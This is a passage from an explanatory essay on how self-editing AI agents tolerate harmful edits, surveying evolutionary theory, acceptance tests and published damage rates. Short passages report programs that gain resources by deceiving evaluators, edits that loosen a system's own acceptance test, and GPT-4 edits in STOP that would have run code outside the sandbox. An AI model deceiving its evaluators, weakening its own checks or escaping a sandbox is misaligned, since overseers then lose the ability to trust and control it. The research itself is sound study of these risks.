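*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), by Claus Wilke and colleagues, tested the prediction with self-copying programs. They let 40 strains evolve for 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, separately, at four times that rate. In 12 of the 40 resulting pairs, the program evolved at the low rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart, and in two of those pairs more than ten times as fast. When the two programs in each of these 12 pairs competed, the faster one always won at low mutation rates and always lost at high ones.

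This effect is known as *survival of the flattest*, because the winners occupy lower but flatter peaks in the fitness landscape. Wilke and Adami report that programs of fixed length became robust by adding redundancy and giving up highly optimised functions, which typically made them copy themselves more slowly.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for the trade-off. Suppose that a genotype is a point in a space with d dimensions, and that fitness falls off from a peak of height h in the shape of a bell curve. Let ν be the square of the ratio between the typical size of a mutation and the width of the peak. A population on the peak then settles at a growth rate of

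h × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2).

In two dimensions, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation (ν = 1) gives a growth rate of 0.76. A peak of height 1 that is ten times as wide as a typical mutation (ν = 0.01) gives 0.90, so the lower, flatter peak outcompetes the higher one. More dimensions make the difference much larger. With 20 dimensions, the rates are 0.00013 and 0.37, respectively.

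If nothing protected AI systems from their own errors, competition among them would favour robust agents over capable ones. Exact copying removes this pressure, because a fragile agent that leaves perfect copies of itself loses nothing when its altered copies fail. It may also let robustness decline, as happened in φ6 viruses when other viruses in the same cell supplied working versions of their faulty proteins.

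### What exact copies guarantee

Harris's main model replaces small random mutations with changes that AI programs design themselves. Each program's code determines how likely it is to propose each possible successor. People decide how much computing power those successors receive, and that amount is the program's fitness. Programs can grow without limit and are very unlikely to recreate an earlier one, so the model treats the possible programs as a tree that branches forever, with no path back to an earlier program. Harris assumes that nearly all possible programs crash or run forever without producing anything.

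In this model, success depends on the fitness of a program's descendants as well as its own. Suppose that program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's line is twice as large as B's. After three, B's line is larger, having grown 3.4-fold to A's 3-fold. A line's *lineage exponent* is its long-run growth factor per generation, here 1 for A and 1.5 for B. It equals the geometric mean over time of the line's average fitness in each generation. A descendant's exponent is never higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes everything the descendant produces. Lines with lower exponents shrink to a negligible share of the population.

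Fitness can still fall to zero if each program has only one possible successor and every successor is worse than its parent, because there are then no alternatives to select from. Harris therefore also assumes that every program has at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and can produce only more copies like itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness must approach the highest value that any chain of successors can reach.

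To illustrate the proof with numbers, let the highest reachable fitness be 10 and η be 0.1. We choose a level just below the top, say 9.5, and divide the population into locked copies with fitness above 9.5 and everything else.

1. Some reachable program has a fitness above 9.5, say 9.8. Its locked copies multiply by 9.8 in every generation.
2. A program outside this group with a fitness of 9.5 or less adds at most 9.5 times its own number to the outside group.
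3. An unlocked program with a fitness above 9.5 sends at least a tenth of its successors into the locked group, so it adds at most 0.9 × 10 = 9 times its number to the outside group.

The outside group therefore grows by a factor of at most 9.5 and the locked group eventually by at least 9.8, so the locked copies come to make up nearly the whole population. The same argument works for any other level below 10.

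The proof does not use robustness. Even if almost all of the 90% of successors that need not be locked copies were broken, fitness would still rise to its maximum. So the strict claim that robustness must come first is false in this model.

However, the theorem takes the highest reachable fitness as given, and fragility may determine what is reachable. A program that breaks under nearly every change has few working successors, and those few may not lead to a better design. The theorem also sets no limit on how long it takes to reach the highest fitness. Harris calculates expected numbers in a population of unlimited size, where a successor with a probability of one in a trillion still appears in that proportion and multiplies. A laboratory that can run only a few thousand candidates would almost certainly never see it.

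The locked copies also nearly stop the search, because they eventually make up almost the whole population and preserve a good design without improving it. This matters unless fitness has reached its limit, and recursive self-improvement is interesting mainly because that limit may be very far away. Harris shows that the guarantee fails when fitness has no upper limit. One new program can be so fit that its successors far outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and nearly 90% of those successors can be worthless. This can happen repeatedly if the next exceptional program arrives soon enough each time. Average fitness still eventually reaches any given level, but a large share of the population may be broken at any given time.

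Harris also considers a weaker safeguard, in which every program has at least a probability η of producing a successor no worse than itself. This guarantees only that the long-run average won't fall below η times the highest reachable fitness, which is 1 in the example above. The difference favours real archives, since a stored file does not change and so resembles a locked copy. But an archive restores only files, not data that a faulty version deleted elsewhere, and someone still has to decide which stored version is best.

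### An imperfect acceptance test

Deciding which changes to keep requires a test, and tests make mistakes. Suppose that out of 100 proposed changes, 5 help, 60 do harm and 35 make no difference. If the test passes 80% of the helpful changes and 5% of the harmful ones, four helpful changes and three harmful ones enter the system. If the system were more robust, so that only 20 of the 100 proposals did harm, the same test would let in one harmful change instead of three.

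| Harmful proposals per 100 | Harmful changes that the test passes | Helpful changes accepted | Harmful changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 5% | 4 | 1 |
| 60 | 1.7% | 4 | 1 |

A fragile system does as well as the robust one if its test is three times as strict with harmful changes and just as good at recognising helpful ones. Robustness and test accuracy can therefore partly replace each other. Foresight can also partly replace robustness, because proposing fewer harmful changes affects the figures in the table in the same way as tolerating more of them.

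Robustness and testing both become more important as improvements get harder to find. If a harmful change sets a system back as much as a helpful one advances it, the fragile system with the ordinary test stops making progress once the share of helpful proposals falls to 3.75%. The robust system can keep improving until the share falls to 1.25%. A test that was good enough early on may therefore let a mature system get steadily worse.

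Robustness provides this advantage only if it removes harmful effects and preserves helpful ones. It may remove helpful effects too, since Wagner's robust RNA molecules had fewer new structures of any kind around them. Suppose that added robustness makes two thirds of both the helpful and the harmful changes neutral. The test then accepts 1.33 helpful changes and one harmful one per 100 proposals. The ratio is still three harmful changes to four helpful ones, and the system improves at a third of its former pace.

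Running the test twice helps if passes and failures are partly luck. When a change has to pass two independent runs, the fragile system accepts 3.2 helpful changes and only 0.15 harmful ones. But if the harmful changes get through because the test never checks what they damage, they will pass the second run too. The system then accepts 3.2 helpful changes and three harmful ones, which is worse than before. Catching those harmful changes requires a new kind of check. An archive allows a system to undo a harmful change, but only after someone notices the damage, and by then later changes may depend on the faulty one.

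*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example of such a gap. An agent has to learn a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to a number based on its last three binary digits. The true rule gives 1 when exactly one of the last two digits is 1. A rival rule gives the third digit from the right. Both rules give 0 for the number 3 and 1 for the numbers 5 and 6, so tests on these three numbers can't distinguish them, but they give different results for the number 1. The test on 6 added no information, because within the family of rules the agent considers, the results for 3 and 5 determine the result for 6. Testing 1 instead would have settled the rule for every number.

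This works because the agent knows in advance what kinds of rule are possible. Lu proves that no general procedure can always produce a finite set of tests guaranteed to expose any difference between arbitrary programs, even if there are only two. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. People can still find conclusive tests for particular programs.

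A system may also aim for a low error rate instead of certainty. Lu compared several rules for deciding when an agent no longer needs a teacher, with a target of at most 2% errors. In one setting, a rule that stopped when the agent's predictions stopped changing left its error rate above the target in 193 of 600 trials. A rule that used fresh test questions did much better. In a setting where unusual inputs were rarer, it released the agent from the teacher in about 91% of trials, and the error rate never exceeded the target. However, an agent can meet a 2% target and still be wrong about some rare inputs, so a self-modifying system could meet the target after every edit while gradually losing abilities that its tests seldom exercise.

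### Foresight and the size of a change

Copies and tests limit the damage from bad proposals, while foresight improves the proposals. Harris divides the change in a population's average fitness into two parts. The first is the gain from selection, which equals the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. The second is the average difference in fitness between offspring and their parents, which is usually negative in organisms. If half a population has a fitness of 1 and half a fitness of 2, selection raises the average from 1.5 to 1.67. If mutations also lower the fitness of offspring by 0.2 on average, the new average is 1.47, which is below the original. An editor whose foresight makes the second part positive can improve a lineage without selection.

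The strongest form of foresight is proof. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program in which one part works on ordinary tasks while another searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, initial code and goal, and whatever its designers know about its environment. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that making the change now will serve its goal better than continuing to search. It has to make this comparison because taking the first small gain it finds might rule out a much larger one.

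If its axioms are true, a Gödel machine never accepts a change that it should expect to be harmful, so it needs no robustness to its own edits. But it also rejects almost all helpful changes, because it cannot prove that they help. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these may include statements that a particular change would help. A bigger problem in practice is that nobody has axioms that settle whether a new prompt makes an agent a better programmer, since that depends on a neural network and on the tasks that people will give it. If 5% of proposed changes helped and the machine could prove the benefit of one in a thousand of those, it would accept one proposal in 20,000. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's design but uses testing instead of proof.

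When a change hasn't been proven to help, the odds that it does depend partly on its size. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher described an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its n traits. One point is the optimum, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

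Let the optimum be at distance 1. A step of size r helps only if more than r/2 of each unit of movement goes towards the optimum. When there are many traits, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction of the optimum. With n traits, the part of a random unit step that goes towards the optimum has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 traits.

- At size 0.1, the step has to exceed 0.05, half a standard deviation. This happens about 31% of the time.
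- At size 0.4, it has to exceed 0.2, two standard deviations. This happens about 2% of the time.

As the step size r approaches zero, the chance that a step helps approaches one half. For a step of fixed size, the chance falls as the organism improves, because the step becomes large relative to the remaining distance to the optimum. When the optimum is only 0.25 away, a step of size 0.1 helps only 2% of the time.

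The model also gives a rough idea of how much foresight helps. Suppose an editor's changes vary as much as random ones, but on average 0.2 of each change's length is towards the optimum, which is still about 78 degrees off the ideal direction. Half of this editor's changes of size 0.4 would help, compared with 2% of random ones. At size 0.8, only 2% of the editor's changes would help. Even a weak sense of direction therefore helps a lot, but an editor can lose the whole benefit by attempting larger changes, as AI systems that redesign their successors could well do. Fisher's model assumes smooth traits and a single peak, so it describes small changes to a network's weights better than edits to code.

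### Language models as editors

Choosing changes that are likely to improve code requires understanding what the program does. The experiment in which Lehman and colleagues repaired five bugs at once was an early sign that language models could do this. In the same 2022 work, they used a model to mutate programs that describe simple walking robots and obtained hundreds of thousands of working designs in a domain the model had not seen in training.

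FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, asked a language model to write new versions of a short function. An automatic evaluator scored each version, and the best ones went into later prompts as examples. In a particular eight-dimensional finite geometry, the system found a larger set of points with no three on a line than mathematicians had known, but it used millions of samples from the model. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve edited whole files of code with stronger models and needed only thousands of samples. One of its results sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, so a system built on language models shortened the training of later ones by about 1%.

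The drop from millions of samples to thousands suggests that better foresight reduces the number of tests a search needs. But both systems still tested every program, discarded the ones that failed, and stored good versions to build on. They also worked on problems with exact scores, such as the size of a set or the running time of a calculation. An agent that edits itself usually aims for something harder to score, such as better general programming ability.

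An editor can also misjudge its own system. The Darwin Gödel Machine was no better than chance at repairing the failures it had seen, and how often such agents make themselves worse is an empirical question. Foresight is weakest when a change has delayed effects or touches parts the editor doesn't understand. If the model that proposes a change also writes the tests for it, the tests may miss the same faults the model missed, and so add little to its judgement.

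### When a system can edit its own safeguards

The calculations so far assume that the test and the archive stay the same while the rest of the system changes, which may not be true in a system that can rewrite all of its code. If an edit loosened the acceptance test so that it passed half of the harmful changes instead of 5%, the fragile system in the example would accept 30 harmful changes for every four helpful ones. The edit might even pass the original test, since a looser test tends to produce higher scores.

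The theoretical models avoid the problem by keeping some parts outside the system's control. Lu's agent can rewrite the procedure that chooses its questions, but not the record of answers or the check that determines when it has learned enough. In Harris's model, locked copies cannot change, and people allocate computing power. Even so, Harris shows that if programs can gain computing power both by being useful and by deceiving their evaluators, and the best programs can do both, selection raises usefulness and deception to their highest levels together. He suggests replacing human judgement with objective criteria, which would remove the reward for deceiving people but would not stop programs from exploiting flaws in the criteria.

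Early molecules had to encode their own error correction, but Eigen's threshold kept them too short to do so. Engineers have already solved that problem for AI systems by building reliable storage and tests that do not depend on the system being tested. A fragile system can rely on these safeguards as long as its edits cannot alter them. If its edits can alter them, it has to survive mistakes in them without help from the tests or archives it has damaged.

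## How often do AI agents harm themselves when they edit their own code or instructions?

The more often an agent's edits cause harm, the more it has to rely on tests, copies and foresight. Published damage rates range from about 2% to 92%, largely because researchers count different things. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 test tasks and tries ten edits, each on a fresh copy of itself. One edit crashes the copy, four lower its score, three make no difference and two raise it. The agent keeps the better of those two, which fixes eight tasks but breaks three that it used to solve, so it ends with a score of 65.

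| What one counts | Out of | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail to run | All attempts | 1 of 10 |
| Edits that lower the score | Edits that run | 4 of 9 |
| Solved tasks that an edit breaks | Tasks solved before the edit | 3 of 60 |
| Runs that end worse than they began | Whole runs | 0 of 1 |

The damage rate of this one run is therefore 10%, 44%, 5% or 0%.

### Edits that stop the agent

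*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described an early agent that could rewrite any of its code while running, including the code that decided what to rewrite. Four of 100 runs on school mathematics problems in several languages stopped unexpectedly. Each run could include many edits, so the share of edits that stopped a run must have been lower than 4%.

The agent had an error handler, which probably kept this figure low. When an action causes an error, the handler abandons the rest of the planned sequence and passes the error message to the language model, which can then try to fix its mistake. Without the handler, the agent's final score fell from 64.2% to 49.4%. Yin and colleagues changed nothing else, so this comparison shows the handler's effect on the score, but it doesn't show the effect on the number of runs that stopped.

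The fatal edits were typically to the self-improvement module. If an edit breaks the code that solves mathematics problems, the improvement loop can still read the error and repair the damage, but it cannot do this if the edit breaks the loop itself. A separate program that restarted the last working version would presumably have removed this danger.

The rate also depends on what the agent edits. When Rong He had two small models revise their own written instructions, about 2% of 972 revisions were unusable. But when the Darwin Gödel Machine tried to edit its own code to do better on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, only about half of its attempts produced a working agent.

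Smaller scaffolds seem to be safer. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) used a scaffold with only a prompt and a loop with one retry. They tried 48 first edits without choosing among them, and the scores varied too little for any edit to have disabled the agent. However, they replaced edits that did not apply cleanly, so their results leave out one common kind of failure.

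### Edits that run but lower the score

Darzi and colleagues tested two models on two programming benchmarks, with twelve runs for each combination. The 48 edits made almost no difference on average.

| Model and benchmark | Original scaffold | After one unselected edit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 80.6% |
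| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 22.2% |

Scores varied somewhat more among the edited scaffolds than among repeated tests of the original, which suggests that individual edits typically helped or hurt by about three points. Testing many edits and keeping the best agent could therefore find improvements, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 65.2% on Polyglot after such a search.

A weaker model did far worse at editing its own instructions. Rong He gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, three lines of sound instructions, showed it one of its failures and asked it to revise the instructions. Only 4 of 27 usable revisions beat the original, and accuracy fell by 19.0 percentage points on average. Out of 180 questions, the typical revision corrected about 10 wrong answers and made about 44 right answers wrong.

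Most of the broken answers failed because the model ran out of space before answering, used the wrong format or left out the answer line. The original instructions told it to reason briefly and end with a line in a fixed format, and most revisions rewrote that instruction. Revisions that kept it lost 4.9 points on average, while the others lost 26.0. Strict scoring also accounted for some of the damage, because more lenient scoring with more space to answer reduced the average loss to 9.8 points.

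In a later experiment, the software around the model supplied the format instruction, so the model could not change it. Revisions then broke only 5% to 7% of correct answers, and revisions of sound instructions lowered accuracy by at most one point on average. This design may not account for all of the large improvement, because the later experiment also used different questions, a different layout for the instructions and a more precise version of the model.

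The results also depended on the quality of the original instructions. When these contained deliberate errors, 21 of 28 revisions by the same model improved them, with an average gain of 5.4 points. An agent that mostly does damage when it has nothing obvious to fix can therefore look good at self-modification when it starts with an obvious fault. Similarly, crossover in genetic programming harmed the small expression tree more often once the tree had solved its problem.

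### Repairs that break something else

Many recent agents keep a library of *skills*, reusable instructions and code for particular kinds of task. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly revise a skill document. The usual test accepts a revision if it raises the average score on validation tasks. A revision that repairs five tasks and breaks three therefore passes, although luck alone would produce a split at least that favourable 36% of the time. SAGE compares the old and new versions task by task and accepts a revision only if luck is unlikely to explain the repairs. Eight repairs and no breakages would pass, because luck would produce that result only 0.4% of the time.

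Wang and colleagues measured the share of already solved tasks that an accepted revision broke. Under the usual acceptance rule, this share ranged from 2.4% to 45.6% across five benchmarks and four models. SAGE lowered the share in 19 of the 20 benchmark-model combinations and left it unchanged in the other. For DeepSeek-V4 on a set of advanced mathematics questions, the share fell from 36.5% to 0%, and the final score rose from 34.2 to 48.8.

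Both rules received proposals from the same optimiser with the same budget, so the difference comes from the rules. Part of the fall in breakages may follow from SAGE's design, because it also rejects any revision that breaks too many validation tasks. The final scores are better evidence, since a rule could avoid all breakages by rejecting every revision. SAGE's scores were higher in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. But Wang and colleagues compare SAGE only with other acceptance rules, not with the unedited document, so we can't tell how much of this advantage came from good revisions and how much from refusing bad ones.

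In *Self-Regression-Test*, Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a tool that tests each skill update against the skill's past successes and failures, then accepts it, sends it back for repair or rejects it. They independently checked a sample of 150 updates that agents had proposed and found that 57 (38%) were harmful.

Yi and colleagues deliberately oversampled updates that their tool had flagged, so that the sample would include enough harmful ones. Rejected updates made up 30% of the sample but only 7.8% of all proposals, so the harmful share of the sample is not the share among all proposals. They do not report the latter, but the sample sizes set limits on it.

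| The tool's decision | Updates in the sample | Share of all updates | Harmful in the lowest case | Harmful in an illustrative case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 60 | 75.3% | 0 | 7 |
| Send back for repair | 45 | 16.9% | 12 | 10 |
| Reject | 45 | 7.8% | 45 | 40 |
| **Harmful share of all updates** | | | **12%** | **19%** |

The rate could be as low as about 12% if the tool rejected as many of the harmful updates as possible. It could in theory be as high as 72%, but only if the tool accepted nearly all the harmful updates, and it identified most of them in the audit. The last column is only an example of how a fairly accurate tool might have divided the updates. A rate near 20% seems more likely than 38%.

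People also break skills when they edit them. Yi and colleagues examined 204 human-written changes to a public skill library, and 11.3% later needed a fix because they had broken something that worked before. This count excludes damage that nobody fixed, so the rate is not directly comparable with the audit's rate.

### Runs that end worse than they began

In 92% of the Gödel Agent's 100 runs, performance dropped at some point. The share of edits that did harm could be much lower, because a run can include many edits. If every run had included ten edits, each with a 22% chance of causing a drop, 92% of runs would have had at least one drop. With 30 edits per run, an 8% chance per edit would have been enough.

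Only 14% of the runs ended with a lower score than the starting policy. When its score fell, the agent could change direction or return to an earlier version, and some of its gains came after repeated failures. On a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24, after six failed attempts to improve, it replaced its language-model method with a search algorithm and solved every puzzle.

Whether a run improves at all can depend on the strength of the model. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program that asks a language model for improved versions of any piece of code and returns the best one. They applied this program to itself for several rounds and measured how well each version improved solutions to a difficult pattern-finding problem. With GPT-4, average performance rose over five runs, but it fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral,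 which are weaker models. Only three of GPT-3.5's 25 runs (12%) gained at least 3%.

Each model started with the same program and the same problem, so this is fairly clean evidence that a stronger model helps. The original program scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4, and GPT-4's advantage appeared only when the models began to edit the program.

GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed strategies that left a short solution intact but damaged the improvement program. One strategy replaced text at random, with a small probability for each line. If that probability were 1%, a ten-line solution would stay unchanged 90% of the time, but a 60-line program only 55% of the time. STOP also kept only the current version, so a bad version could produce an even worse one. An archive of earlier versions might have saved some of GPT-3.5's runs, but the experiment did not test this.

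A stronger model may also be more likely to remove safeguards. When Zelikman and colleagues generated 10,000 edits each with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, 0.42% of GPT-4's edits would have run code outside the protective sandbox, compared with 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4's comments usually gave efficiency as the reason. This kind of damage would not show up in an agent's score.

Over long runs, an agent can also lose old abilities while it improves at new tasks. Yi and colleagues let agents revise their skills over 600 to 1,000 rounds, with and without regression tests. Success on old tasks fell by 13.9 points on average without the tests and by 5.0 points with them. Success on new tasks was nearly the same (55.1% without the tests and 54.1% with them). The benefit remained when both versions received identical proposals, so it came from the testing procedure.

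How the agents obtained their tests also mattered. Among updates that passed only after a repair, Yi and colleagues found that 9% damaged old abilities when the tests stayed fixed during the repair, compared with 24% when a model wrote new tests after seeing the proposed update. Tests were also least effective when the same model wrote them and ran the agent, which was true for all five models compared. Tests evidently work better when they are written without reference to the edit and by a different model from the one that made it.

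### When most sessions change nothing

In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used an even stricter test for agents that edit their weights instead of their code or instructions. The agents carried out household tasks in a text simulation. Between "days" of work, each agent had a "night" to examine its record, write a short program that changed some of its weights, and compare the edited version with the unedited one on the same tasks. It could keep an edit only after a final check on 256 tasks it had not used that night.

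Over four nights, the largest agent, with 27 billion parameters, kept one edit, which raised its success rate on new tasks from 41.6% to 45.2%. On the first and third nights, it found no edit worth submitting to the final check. On the fourth, an edit seemed to help on the practice tasks. The reserved tasks did not confirm the gain, so the agent withdrew the edit, which a weaker test might have accepted.

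None of the smaller models kept an edit. The 4-billion-parameter model ran 15 comparisons, and 14 gave clear results against its edits. The 9-billion-parameter model never started a comparison, and its edit failed the final check. The 2-billion-parameter model completed too few tasks to begin.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability appears with scale, but the evidence from the number of nights is weak because the two middle-sized models had only one night each. Even if each had the largest model's one-in-four chance of keeping an edit per night, there would still be a 56% chance that both failed. The way they failed is more informative, since one found almost only harmful edits and the other did not test its edit. The strict test and the unchanged copy prevented lasting damage at every model size, but every agent had both, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

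### Is self-modification mostly destructive?

Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's attempts to edit its own code on SWE-bench probably did harm. About half failed to produce a working agent. Rong He found that the working agents scored 1.1 points higher than their parents on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2, and that a typical edit fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. If the score changes followed a bell curve, about 44% of the working agents scored lower than their parents. In total, about seven in ten attempts either failed or appeared to make the agent worse, although some of the apparent losses would have been noise.

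The best score in that run still rose from 20% to 50%. In a comparison run, every working agent replaced its parent whether or not it was better, and the best score in 80 attempts was 23.3%. Rong He also simulated the main run with edits that had no effect on average, some helping and others harming. With selection and an archive, the simulated runs typically reached 51%. A system can therefore improve substantially even if most of its attempts do harm, as long as it can recognise and keep the ones that help.

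Some systems do less damage. The edits to Darzi and colleagues' small scaffold were close to neutral on average, and probably only a minority of the skill updates in the audit were harmful. Qwen3-4B's revisions were mostly destructive when the original instructions were sound but mostly helpful when they were faulty. These figures suggest that an unselected edit to an agent that already works well seldom improves it much, but they do not support a general rule that most self-modifications are destructive.

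It is harder to tell whether stronger models will make tests and sturdy designs less necessary. STOP varied the model, the comparisons of acceptance tests varied the test, and the Gödel Agent experiment varied the design by removing the error handler. SAGE came closest to varying two of these at once, trying two acceptance rules with each of four models. Under the usual rule, the four models broke 39% to 46% of solved tasks on one benchmark and 2% to 6% on another, so the choice of benchmark mattered far more than the choice of model. But all four were capable recent models, and including a much weaker or stronger one might have changed the result.

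## Do successive generations of self-editing agents become easier to modify?

We can test whether an agent becomes more robust as it improves by following one line of descent and checking whether later members are easier to modify than earlier ones. Comparing damage rates across different agents can't settle this, because their models and tests also differ. "Easier to modify" can mean that more edits leave a working agent, or that edits raise the score by more. The public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine contain evidence on both, and the results differ between the two.

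### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one simple coding agent. The agent used a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools. One ran shell commands, and the other could view a file or overwrite all of it, but could not edit individual lines. The system made 80 attempts to produce a new agent, each in five steps.

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
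2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the parent's record of one failed task and proposes a general improvement to the agent.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents on the SWE-bench benchmark attempt 200 in total.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

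The last step admits only viable modifications, but it does not require improvement, so a child that scores lower than its parent can still have descendants. For an agent with score s and n working children, the chance of selection in the first step is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

When neither agent has children, one that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has four working children and the other still has none, it is only about twice as likely. The agents cannot edit the selection rule, the tests or the archive.

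The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents added tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and began making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors had scored below their parents, so a rule that kept only improvements would have cut off that lineage.

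Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part changed. The Polyglot scores below come from the 50-task subset they used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset | SWE-bench edits that gave a working agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

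Zhang and colleagues conclude that both self-editing and the archive are essential. The archive clearly made a large difference. The case for self-editing depends on whether agents that got better at coding also got better at improving themselves.

### More working agents, if they edit themselves

Rong He re-examined the logs in October 2026 and compared the first and second halves of each SWE-bench run. (The count of working agents in the full system comes out slightly lower than in the original paper.)

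| Editor | First half | Second half | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent edits itself | 43% | 55% | 49% |
| The initial agent makes every edit | 42% | 23% | 33% |

On Polyglot, 75% of self-edits gave a working agent, compared with 23% of the initial agent's edits.

Each half of a SWE-bench run had only about 40 attempts, so chance alone would produce a change as large as the rise from 43% to 55% about a quarter of the time, and one as large as the fall from 42% to 23% about one time in twenty. The evidence for a difference between the two editors is much stronger. Rong He pooled 322 attempts on both benchmarks and estimated how the probability of a working child changes with the parent's score. By these estimates, as the parent's score rises from 20% to 40%, the initial editor's probability of success falls from 42% to about 10%, while a self-editor's rises from 43% to about 57%.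 The difference between the two trends is more than four times its standard error.

Later agents therefore became harder for the initial agent to modify. For the agents themselves, modification became no harder and perhaps somewhat easier.

### Later agents were not easier to improve

The edits did not become more valuable. A typical working edit on SWE-bench repaired only slightly more tasks than it broke. The average gain was 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the true average could easily be zero. Rong He also found that better parents did not produce larger gains, and that the average gain fell by 2.1 points every ten generations.

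We should expect some of that fall even if later agents are no more fragile. Suppose every edit lets an agent solve 10% of the tasks it used to fail and makes it fail 10% of those it used to solve.

| Tasks solved out of 100 | Repaired | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 80 | 2 | 8 | −6 |

A stronger agent has fewer failures to repair and more abilities to lose. An agent that solves 80 tasks would have to break fewer than 2.5% of them, a quarter of the original rate, to gain from an average edit. To keep improving through unselected edits, an agent therefore has to become more robust against regressions. The falling gains suggest that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did not become robust enough to offset this effect.

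Edits also repaired the failures that prompted them no more often than other failures, so those failures did not seem to guide the edits. If seeing a failure had raised its chance of repair by eight percentage points, Rong He's test would have detected this 89% of the time. The design may explain the result, because o1 is instructed to propose something general and the agent that writes the code never sees the failure. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines.

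Selection could still have raised the best score by 30 points. Rong He simulated edits whose effects averaged zero but varied as much as those of the real edits, and the results matched all three SWE-bench runs fairly well.

| Run | Highest score observed | Median in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-editing | 50% | 51% | 37% to 65% |
| Initial agent makes every edit | 39% | 44% | 31% to 59% |
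| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23% to 27% |

A rough calculation shows why selection among aimless edits can raise the score. The real effects of edits had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 10 points here, so three rounds of choosing the best of ten would raise the score by about 30 points. This overstates the gain somewhat because noisy tests don't always identify the best agent. The simulation shows that such selection is enough to explain the rise, although better editing could also have contributed.

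It also weakens the case for self-editing on SWE-bench. The initial editor scored 39%, which is within the range of simulated self-editing runs, so the 11-point gap between two single runs could be luck. The Polyglot evidence is stronger, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, well above the initial editor's 28%.

Rong He's controlled studies suggest that an editor can gain more when the failures have a common cause. In one study, a small model revised its own instructions over eight rounds. Each revision was kept if the score on a separate set of questions did not fall. When the instructions contained a planted error, accuracy on new questions rose by 14.5 points, in each case because the model removed the error. When the instructions were sound, accuracy rose by 0.4 points. Restricting each revision to one part of the instructions gave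 similar results, as did GEPA, an established prompt optimiser.

A further experiment used an agent that wrote short programs with the help of editable code. Edits raised its accuracy by 11.2 points on average when the editor was told which piece to change, compared with 4.4 points when it could rewrite everything. More than half of the working full rewrites reproduced the agent exactly. The full rewrites were safer, breaking 0.3% of correct answers compared with about 5% for the targeted edits.

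Later systems are designed to give the editor better evidence. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lets the editor compare two of an agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Suppose a failed task depends on six parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An editor that sees only this failure has a one-in-six chance of guessing the faulty part. If a second failure has the same cause and involves only two of those six parts, the chance rises to one in two. The system raised its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This gain came from the whole search, so it does not show how much safer or better a typical edit became.

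### Sturdier code or a better-suited editor?

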